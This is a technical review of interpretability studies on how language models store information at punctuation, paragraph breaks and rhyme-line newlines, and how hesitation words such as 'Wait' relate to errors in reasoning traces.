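Across the four models tested, deleting punctuation lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on MMLU and 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as a sign that models keep important context in these tokens, but the lower scores could also come from lost meaning or unfamiliar text. Removing "in" or a comma can change what a question means. The GPT-4o condition was meant to prevent that, but the resulting text is still unlike most of what the models were trained on.

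### Attention sinks

A token can also matter as an attention sink, without storing anything about the passage. Because attention weights sum to one, an attention head (one of several units in each layer that compute their own weights) has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant, and a sink takes up the spare attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the heads in Llama and other widely used models. It stresses that a token is a sink only if it gets heavy attention and contributes little content.

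Punctuation can be a sink too. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and OLMo have two sinks in ordinary prose: the marker that opens the text and the first delimiter, such as a semicolon. Llama 3.1 8B uses only the opening marker. One suggested reason is that Llama 3.1 was trained on far more code, where a semicolon has a meaning.

A token with a tiny value contributes little, however much attention it gets. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that the value at the sink is typically 3 to 10 times smaller than an ordinary value in the same head. However, *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that sink values tend to point in the opposite direction to those of meaningful tokens, and argues that sinks actively suppress information.

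Attention maps therefore exaggerate the importance of punctuation. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removed the part of the attention pattern that cannot affect the output in BERT, an older language model, and much of the apparent focus on punctuation disappeared. The following tests differ in how well they distinguish an attention sink from a token that stores information.

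| Test at a comma | If it is only a sink | If it stores content |
|---|---|---|
| Measure attention | may be high | may be high |
| Multiply attention by the size of the value | low | higher |
| Delete the comma or set its state to zero | output may get worse | output gets worse |
| Replace its state with the average comma state | little change | output gets worse |
| Swap in the state from a different text | little change | output shifts towards that text |

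Deleting or zeroing a comma's state can't show whether the comma stored information about the passage or served as an attention sink, because a model that loses a sink has to send the spare attention to other tokens, which can also do damage. Replacing the state with an average comma state removes whatever was specific to the passage, but the comma can still serve as a sink.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

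The best evidence for storage comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which used the more discriminating tests. The researchers gave the open model Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the story stops at "John feels very". The model should assign a higher probability to "excited" if John is the one who loves parties, and to "nervous" if he is the one who hates them.

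The heads that carry John's attitude forward attend mainly to the comma after "John hates parties", even when attention is weighted by the size of the values. To test whether the comma holds the attitude, Tigges and colleagues swapped in values from a story with the opposite preferences. They also froze the attention pattern so that the model couldn't stop attending to the altered commas. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct word.

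| Values swapped | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma | −38% |
| The comma only | −37% |

So the comma had as much influence as all the words before it. If it were only an attention sink, swapping it for another sink would not have reversed John's attitude.

Storage mattered more at longer distances. With full stops in place of commas and no extra text, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them. When the researchers added 22 tokens of irrelevant detail after each preference, such as the colour of someone's hat, the ratio rose to 1.15. They suggest that models with long contexts may rely on such summaries even more, but 22 tokens is a short distance to extrapolate from.

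Tigges and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction in the hidden states represents how positive or negative a text is. They then tested this direction on real film reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia had classified correctly. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much. Replacing each comma's entire state with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points, so most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to have been sentiment.

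Summaries also form on ordinary words. In the party stories, the repeated name "John" collects information from the earlier phrase, as does the word "movie" in GPT-2's version of a film review task. Punctuation may just be a convenient place for summaries because it comes right after a complete clause.

### Differences between models

Some models don't use punctuation this way. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the states at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time, to see whether the model needed them to answer. They also zeroed the states at all other tokens to see whether the punctuation states were enough.

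| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | the first layer only |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | none |

In three of Gemma's layers the punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, which suggests that the same information was also available elsewhere.

In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient. This is less striking than it looks, because the example prompts end with a question mark. If GPT-2 gives its answer from that position, zeroing it would remove the answer whichever token stood there. Oddly, accuracy in layer 4 was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the full stops were zeroed. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other words "dilute" the question mark. The model might also behave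 erratically because the zeroed states are so unlike normal ones.

Their swap test is more informative about full stops. They replaced the state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answers matched the new sentence about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4 and about 20% at other layers. GPT-2's result also peaked at layer 4, while the swap had little effect on Gemma. In both GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the sentence's words stopped affecting the answers at about the layer where swapping the full stop began to affect them. We would expect this if the sentence's content moves to its full stop in the early layers.

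Context window length can't explain why DeepSeek relied on punctuation more than Gemma did. Chauhan and colleagues speculate that models with short windows compress text earlier, but by their figures DeepSeek's window (16,000 tokens) is longer than Gemma's (8,000). Size alone can't explain the difference either, because Pythia-2.8B, which stored sentiment at its commas, is larger than all three models (GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma). The three models were also trained differently, and the researchers fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two. The cause is therefore unknown, and a finding about punctuation in one model may not hold in another.

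### Decoding the next paragraph

While these experiments concern text the model has already read, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text a model had not yet written in *Parascopes*. They had Llama 3.2 3B write up to a million short documents, saved the hidden states at the double newline between paragraphs, and built two decoders to predict the next paragraph from those states.

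The continuation decoder needs no training. It gives the same model a prompt containing only the opening marker and a double newline, and replaces the newline's hidden states with the saved ones. The model then writes up to 128 tokens with no other access to the original document.

The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of the next paragraph from the newline's states in the last 12 layers. SONAR then turns the predicted vector into a paragraph.

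They scored the guesses by using an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, then measuring the cosine similarity between vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

| Text compared with the actual next paragraph | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Written from a blank prompt (chance) | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| Written after seeing the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
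| Autoencoder decoder | 0.55 |
| Regenerated from the full preceding text | 0.82 |
| Actual paragraph, compressed and restored by SONAR | 0.94 |

The realistic ceiling is 0.82, because the model doesn't write exactly the same paragraph twice. Both decoders did far better than chance and about as well as revealing five tokens. This comparison may favour the revealed tokens, since embedding models tend to give extra weight to the start of a text.

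The decoders recover topics better than details. A language model judge rated 76% of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs as at least in a related field, compared with 43% for the continuation decoder and 4% for chance. But only 3% of the autoencoder decoder's paragraphs and 15% of the continuation decoder's shared moderately specific details with the original. For a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto, the autoencoder decoder described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The continuation decoder also described a conference, but left the date, place and field blank.

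These scores don't show that the newline holds a plan, because the chance baseline has no access to the preceding text. If a document has discussed poetry for three paragraphs, a record of those paragraphs would be enough to guess that the fourth is about poetry. Pochinkov and colleagues don't include a fairer baseline, which would predict the next paragraph from a summary of the previous one. They do acknowledge that a decoder might use correlations to infer a plan that the model doesn't have.

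The decoders did worse on whole documents. A similar linear map used the newline after the prompt to predict an outline of everything the model would write. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details. Because the prompt names the subject, even the 54% match rate is weak evidence of planning.

### A change of topic at the break

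In a second experiment, Pochinkov and colleagues separated the next topic from the previous one by asking Gemma 2 9B for two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture. They chose this model because Llama 3 merges a full stop and a double newline into one token. They applied the continuation decoder to every token near the break and compared the results with the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of topics, average similarity was 0.12 before the double newline, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it.

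The newline's state therefore holds more than a summary of the preceding paragraph. But the prompt had already named the new topic, so the model may just have retrieved the next instruction. The low score before the break is also hard to interpret, because the continuation decoder can reveal only what the model would write from that position. In the middle of a sentence about blockchain, the model would finish the sentence, so a token there could hold information about Mayan architecture that the decoder doesn't show.

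To test whether the newline itself brings up the new topic, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced other tokens near the break with double newlines. Similarity to the second paragraph was 0.62 at the original break and 0.45 at a newline placed five tokens too early, both far above the usual 0.12. The newline therefore seems to prompt the retrieval, but the results varied a good deal from case to case, and the researchers conclude that this happens in certain cases but not in general.

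They also combined layers from two runs, one about to produce a paragraph on kidney disease and the other a paragraph on monster trucks. The layers about 60–80% of the way through the model had the most influence on the topic of the decoder's text. This shows that the newline's state can steer a model that has no other context. In a real document, later tokens can also attend to the prompt, so the model may not need the information stored at the newline.

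### Preparation or by-product

A hidden state can contain information that predicts later text even if the model didn't compute it for later use. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes information because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions. At a paragraph break, knowing the topic helps predict the first word of the next paragraph, so breadcrumbs could explain most of what the decoders recover.

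Later positions attend to earlier ones, so training can teach a model to prepare for later tokens. If the model predicts token 20 badly, training can adjust how it computes the state at token 10. Wu and colleagues prevented such adjustments, so that each state was trained only to predict its own next token, and called the result a myopic model. The table shows the prediction error of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (lower is better).

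| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of earlier text without any preparation. Preparation also made the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next token. A model that only had to predict the next token, using earlier states from a separate ordinary model, improved only to 3.26.

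Models learn to prepare when a task requires it. In an artificial task, a two-layer model sometimes had to add up a function of ten earlier numbers. The ordinary model learned to compute the function at each number as it arrived and had almost no error, while the myopic model was little better than one that always answered zero. Wu and colleagues also found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that internal states mostly predicted the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but also predicted much later tokens in models trained to find paths.

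Filler is one of the clearest candidates for preparation, because a model doesn't need a fact such as tungsten's atomic number to predict another dot. Wu and colleagues' multiplication tests suggest that filler is useful because of pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes a third possibility, called circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned because it helps in one place may also run where it has no immediate use.

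Rofin and colleagues repeated the myopic experiment with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with an error of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. This fits poorly with the idea that preparation matters mainly in large models. However, Rofin and colleagues may have widened the gap by also stopping later errors from training the weights that produce keys and values, which Wu and colleagues allowed. The models still learned simple grammar under myopic training, so whatever they lost was probably more complex.

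For a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into many features. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to these predictions than the features that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

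The test covers short distances in ordinary text and doesn't examine paragraph breaks separately, so it can't rule out preparation at those breaks. But it does show that predicting later text from a newline isn't evidence of preparation by itself. Information that has little bearing on the next word, such as a rhyme due at the end of the line, would be better evidence.

### Newlines that mark a full line

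Some newlines depend on line width rather than content. Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them learns where to break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and the model predicted the breaks reliably by the third line.

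The model never sees characters, only tokens, so it has to count:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline and estimates the line width from earlier lines.
2. It compares the two to estimate how much space remains.
3. It compares that space with the length of the word it expects to write next, and predicts a newline if the word won't fit.

In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine, including the space before it, so the model breaks the line.

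Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses its count. A linear probe could read the count very accurately after an early layer. Removing the part of the hidden state that holds the count greatly worsened predictions of newlines but hardly affected predictions of other tokens. Replacing the count in the aluminum example with other values could change whether the model broke the line.

When a model wraps text at a fixed width, it must predict the next word before it writes a newline, because it has to judge whether that word fits on the line. The need to make this choice is enough to explain the lookahead. From such a newline, an observer can infer only that the next word was too long for the remaining space. Anyone using newlines to predict where a text is heading must first separate paragraph breaks from wrapped lines.

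## Line breaks in rhyming verse as a test of planning

A rhyming couplet avoids the main weakness of the experiments on paragraph breaks, where knowing the next topic also helps the model predict the very next word. In a couplet, the last word of the first line restricts the last word of the second, about eight tokens later, but hardly restricts the words in between. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the next line can start with "and" whatever its last word is. If the model stores information about the coming rhyme at the newline and later uses it to choose the rhyming word, it has stored that information well before needing it. Researchers can also change the rhyme while keeping the meaning, for example by swapping "fright" for "fear".

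A model can rhyme without planning the rhyme in advance, because it can still attend to the first line when it reaches the end of the second. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call this improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A model that plans would instead choose a rhyming word first, such as "rabbit", and then write a line that leads to it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular word or concept to appear more than one token later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the planned one so that it fits. For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write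 "is" next with or without that representation, so this is not backward planning.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see when the model chose "rabbit", they used a transcoder, a separately trained model that imitates an MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $h$, turns it into a long list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and reconstructs the MLP's output from that list:

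$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which ideally stands for a single concept, and each feature adds its matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the hidden state. Researchers can suppress a feature by giving it a negative value, or inject one by adding its column. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can write to several later layers.

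Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well. They also suppressed both features and injected one for "green", taken from another poem, testing one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. On a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with an injected word in 70% of cases.

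The 70% shows that the newline can control the ending, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku plans without intervention. The injected words didn't have to rhyme. For example, Haiku ended a line with "green" after one that ended with "light". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the study did not analyse the hidden states at the last word of the first line, so the newline may not be the only place that matters. Outsiders cannot check this, because neither Haiku nor its transcoder is public.

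### Readable at the newline, but rarely used

Ma and Rui found that Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme stored at its newline, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. They tested 14 open models in all, comparing a probe at the newline with one at the first token of the second line to see how model size affects how well the rhyme can be read. In Gemma 3, the newline probe's advantage rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the newline probe had no clear advantage in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it did in the largest ones.

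At least six models therefore had a clear signal at the newline: the four sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In five of them, swapping the newline's states in every layer produced the other rhyme in at most 2% of completions. The same swap at the last word of the first line produced it in 75–90% of completions in the larger models and 37% in the smallest Gemma, so the method itself was not at fault. Replacing the last word's state with zeros, or with the state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme in the two models tested.

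A successful probe at a newline is therefore poor evidence that the model will use the information the probe detects. The same doubt applies to decoders that recover the next paragraph's topic from a paragraph break.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui could follow the rhyme from one token to the other:

1. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line, and replacing that word's state changes how the second line ends.
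2. In layers 28 and 30, five attention heads at the newline copy the information across. The three most focused heads place 95–99% of their attention on the last word.
3. From about layer 30, replacing the last word's state has much less effect. Replacing the newline's state at layer 33 alone produces the other rhyme in 63% of completions.

To check the second step, Ma and Rui recorded these heads' outputs at the newline when only the last word's state came from the other poem. They inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run and got the other rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Replacing the outputs of random sets of heads, or of the MLPs at the newline, had no effect. But these figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the effect of the layer-33 swap ranged from 40% to 90% across the pairs.

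Gemma's newline could hold information about the first line rather than a plan for the second. The five heads copy information from "fright" to the newline, and the constraint "must rhyme with fright" would be enough to explain the effect of the swaps. Haiku's newline, by contrast, held specific candidates for the last word. Ma and Rui count a position as a planning site if swapping its state changes the rhyme, but this test doesn't distinguish a stored sound from a chosen word.

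### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a method that needs no transcoder. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 first lines with each rhyme, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector:

$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar h_{\text{old rhyme}}\big)$$

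They then added this vector at a single token of a new first line with the old rhyme. Adding it at the last word of the line worked in every model, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Individual features also show this difference. Gemma 2 9B has a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active at the newline after such a word if the word ends the first line of a couplet, but not if it ends the second, when no rhyme is due. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the words, but it is not active at the newline.

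Steering at the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning. Making the state at "brick" resemble the state at "pain" changes which rhyme the model should produce, so even a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would switch. Maar and colleagues therefore also examined the words leading up to the rhyme. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards a rhyme with "light", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

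Some of that success could come from the poem's subject. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, so the second line may point to "light" even if the model has not planned a rhyme. The steering results are better evidence because the first line keeps its original ending, yet the missing word matched the new rhyme nearly as often. However, a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may carry some of those words' meaning as well as their sound.

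Even the two Gemma models that use the newline don't depend entirely on it. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, but not when they blocked both. This is compatible with Ma and Rui's result if the model normally takes the rhyme from the newline in later layers but can use the last word instead. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read from both positions. In four examples, these heads accounted for 59–93% of the effect of steering.

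Maar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a specific word, either "night" or "light", after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so stored information about the sound alone would not determine which one the model wrote. Steering at the newline changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 points in Gemma 3 27B. Steering there can therefore influence the larger model's choice of word as well as the rhyme sound, though it influences the word less reliably. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models grow.

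### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace how Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters write couplets. They found that the larger models start the second line with little planning. As that line nears its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The rhyme-sound features there then activate similar features in the second line, which make rhyming words more likely. In one example, the first line ends in "stayed", and halfway through the second line the model retrieves the "-ayed" sound, which leads it to end the line with "laid".

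This explains how Qwen3-32B could not use a rhyme that probes can read at the newline. If it works like the smaller models in its family, it looks up the rhyme near the end of the line and doesn't need an earlier copy.

To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a fairly large effect, because even the 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed in only about 60% of couplets. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they didn't lead up to it any better. While still steering the model, Hanna and Ameisen had it complete both the new line and the original one. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so they conclude that the models do little backward planning.

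Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen, partly because they used a more sensitive test. They removed the first line, so the remaining words of the second line were the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, and the steering alone may have been enough to produce it, leaving little for the earlier words to add. A line that leads only weakly to its rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

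Qwen3 models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when "an" was correct. Its features for "accountant" were already active at that point, and removing them made "an" less likely. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active just before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with such features in ordinary prose, larger models wrote a whole phrase that suited the word more often than smaller ones did.

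Models may learn to plan only after they have found easier ways to predict text. Training may also give them little reason to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" in the training text before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might encourage planning more, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

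### Tests on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change a token in between and remove the later word. No feature met all these conditions for "habit". Features for sounds like "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", helped select the word, but the features that produced "habit" mattered only at the last step.

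The same procedure found planning when this model wrote code, so the negative result doesn't simply mean that the procedure fails. But the procedure requires a feature that points to the specific word, so it would miss a stored rhyme sound. A single couplet is also little evidence about the model's poetry in general.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first appeared to find the same planning site as Haiku's in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about", and Jacopin suppressed features for that rhyme and injected "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose to 46% when it was injected at the last token of the prompt, but stayed near 5 in 100 million when it was injected at any other token.

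The sharp peak resembled the result for Haiku, but it occurred at the token just before the rhyme word instead of the newline before the whole line. Adding "around" at that point raises the probability of "around" as the next token, whether or not the model plans. In July 2026, a corrected version of the paper withdrew the claim to have found the same site and reported that the newline had no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

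*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed this up with four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several open transcoders. Even random features had their largest effects near the end of the prompt, although these effects were far smaller than the chosen feature's. The location of the peak therefore mainly shows where the next token is easiest to influence.

The original prompts were missing only one word, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the poem off at the newline before the last line, so that the model had to write the whole line, and injected "around" at that newline. Gemma 2 2B then started the line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the intervention. But it did not switch to rhymes with "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

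This test may have failed because it used the wrong features. The Haiku researchers started from the word "rabbit" and traced back which features had contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open transcoders and instead searched for features whose columns in $W_{\text{dec}}$ pointed to rhyming words. Those features mostly make the model say a word immediately, but a plan could be stored in other kinds of features. A search of all the active features also found no concentration of rhyme-related features at the newline, but it also identified them by the words they point to.

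Replacing the newline's entire hidden state avoids this problem because it transfers any plan stored there, whatever features hold it. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where the rhyme differed, and copied the newline's states from one poem to the other in every layer. Gemma 2 2B produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the copied states, a difference that could easily be chance. The model rhymed with its own third line in only about 30% of samples, so even a complete transfer would have changed only a few hundred lines, but the test would still have detected an effect of 1.4%.

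The poems in each pair differed only in the word that ended the third line, but their newline states were not identical (their cosine similarity went as low as 0.925). The newline therefore held some information about that word, although this information did not affect the rhyme.

### Where the results agree and where they conflict

The table covers only tests that changed something at the newline. "Other rhyme" is the share of completions that rhymed with the poem that supplied the swapped states.

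| Model | Intervention at the newline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | inject a word's feature | line ends in that word in 70% of 25 poems | Anthropic's 2025 study |
| Gemma 3 27B | swap states in all layers | other rhyme in 67% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 3 1B to 12B | swap states in all layers | other rhyme in 0–1% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 9B | add a steering vector | pronounced change of rhyme | Maar and colleagues |
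| Gemma 2 2B | swap states in all layers | other rhyme in 0.9%, against 0.3% without the swap | Jacopin |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 32B | swap states in all layers | other rhyme in 1–7% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3 1B to 70B | swap states in all layers | other rhyme in 0–2% | Ma and Rui |

Size explains part of the pattern. In both generations of Gemma, the larger model uses the newline and the smallest does not, and Jacopin's negative results all come from small models. But size doesn't explain everything, because Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma 2 9B does. Gemma 3 12B doesn't use it either, despite being larger than Gemma 2 9B, so there is no single size threshold even among Gemma models.

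Tokenization probably doesn't explain the difference between model families, even though Gemma 3 is the only one of the three families in Ma and Rui's study that keeps a comma separate from the newline after it. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect only in Gemma models, and in the examples they give, the first line doesn't end with a comma. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is Gemma's architecture or its training.

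Differences in method don't explain the main results for open models. Jacopin notes that the length of a steering vector varies about tenfold between models, so multiplying every vector by 1.5 disturbs some models much more than others, which weakens comparisons between the 23 models. But Ma and Rui used swaps, which have no strength setting, and also found an effect in Gemma 3 27B and none in Qwen3 or Llama 3. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the test with steering vectors on the largest model of each family.

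Feature discovery matters more for the comparison with Haiku. The choice of features could explain Jacopin's null results from injecting them, but not the result of swapping whole states in Gemma 2 2B. The evidence for Haiku comes only from features, and nobody has published a swap of its newline states between poems with different rhymes.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found some support in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to turn the description back into a hidden state. The description of the newline after the carrot line mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states,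 and added the difference to the newline's state. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

The test covers only one poem, and Opus 4.6's original second line matched word for word the one Anthropic had published for Haiku the year before. If the published example was in Opus 4.6's training data, the newline may have encoded "rabbit" because the model had memorized the line. A newly written couplet would avoid this problem.

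Experiments still conflict directly on whether steering vectors can redirect a model's rhymes. In the earlier paper, Jacopin tried six methods that did not use a transcoder, including steering vectors and activation patching, and none could redirect Gemma 2 2B's rhymes. Steering vectors succeeded less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups, but Maar and colleagues made them work in every model they tested. The difference may be due to the choice of position and layer, since Maar and colleagues searched for the best combination in each model and usually found it at the last word of the first line, in the lower layers. Nobody has tested this by running both set-ups on the same poems.

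The researchers also disagree about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters, while Nainani and colleagues describe a two-billion-parameter model as improvising. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because Maar and colleagues require that a model respond to steering at the last word, while Nainani and colleagues require that it choose a word such as "habit" in advance. A model can meet the first requirement without the second if it keeps the first line's rhyme available and looks it up near the end of the second line. Of the open models tested, Gemma 3 27B comes closest to what the Anthropic researchers described in Haiku, but the only evidence that its newline holds a chosen word, and not just a sound to match, is the experiment with "night" and "light".

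## Hesitation words and step breaks in reasoning traces

Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply, and these chains are full of hesitation words. The model decides where to start a new paragraph and whether to open it with "Wait", whereas the line break in a couplet comes at a fixed place. Because the model produces the hesitation words itself, an observer might learn something from them that they couldn't learn from typed-in dots.

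*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined where four such models expressed uncertainty on math problems. "Wait" appeared in 73.0% of those cases, "maybe" in 32.9% and "hmm" in 8.3%. An observer instead needs to know how often a model is unsure or wrong when it writes "wait".

### Hesitation in right and wrong answers

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning traces that ended in right answers with traces that ended in wrong ones. It averaged the probability that the model gave each word, using only the first token after each double newline. The table shows these averages in per cent for QwQ-32B and R1-32B, two reasoning models built on Qwen2.5. DeepSeek made R1-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning written by its larger model DeepSeek-R1.

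| First word after the break | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15.4 | 25.8 | not listed | not listed |
| Alternatively | 3.7 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Therefore | 4.1 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| The | 5.0 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

The difference for "Wait" is large, but the word doesn't identify errors well. R1-32B answered 81% of the test problems correctly, so the overall chance of a wrong answer was 19%. On these figures, finding a "Wait" at a randomly chosen break raises that chance to roughly 28%.

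Part of that rise may come from difficulty, since a hard problem can cause both hesitation and errors. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by comparing problems of the same grade in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems graded from 1 to 5 by difficulty. Within a grade, a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model (R1-1.5B) wrote more steps when it got the answer wrong, and most of the extra steps were checks or changes of approach. Five grades are coarse, so the failed problems may still have been harder.

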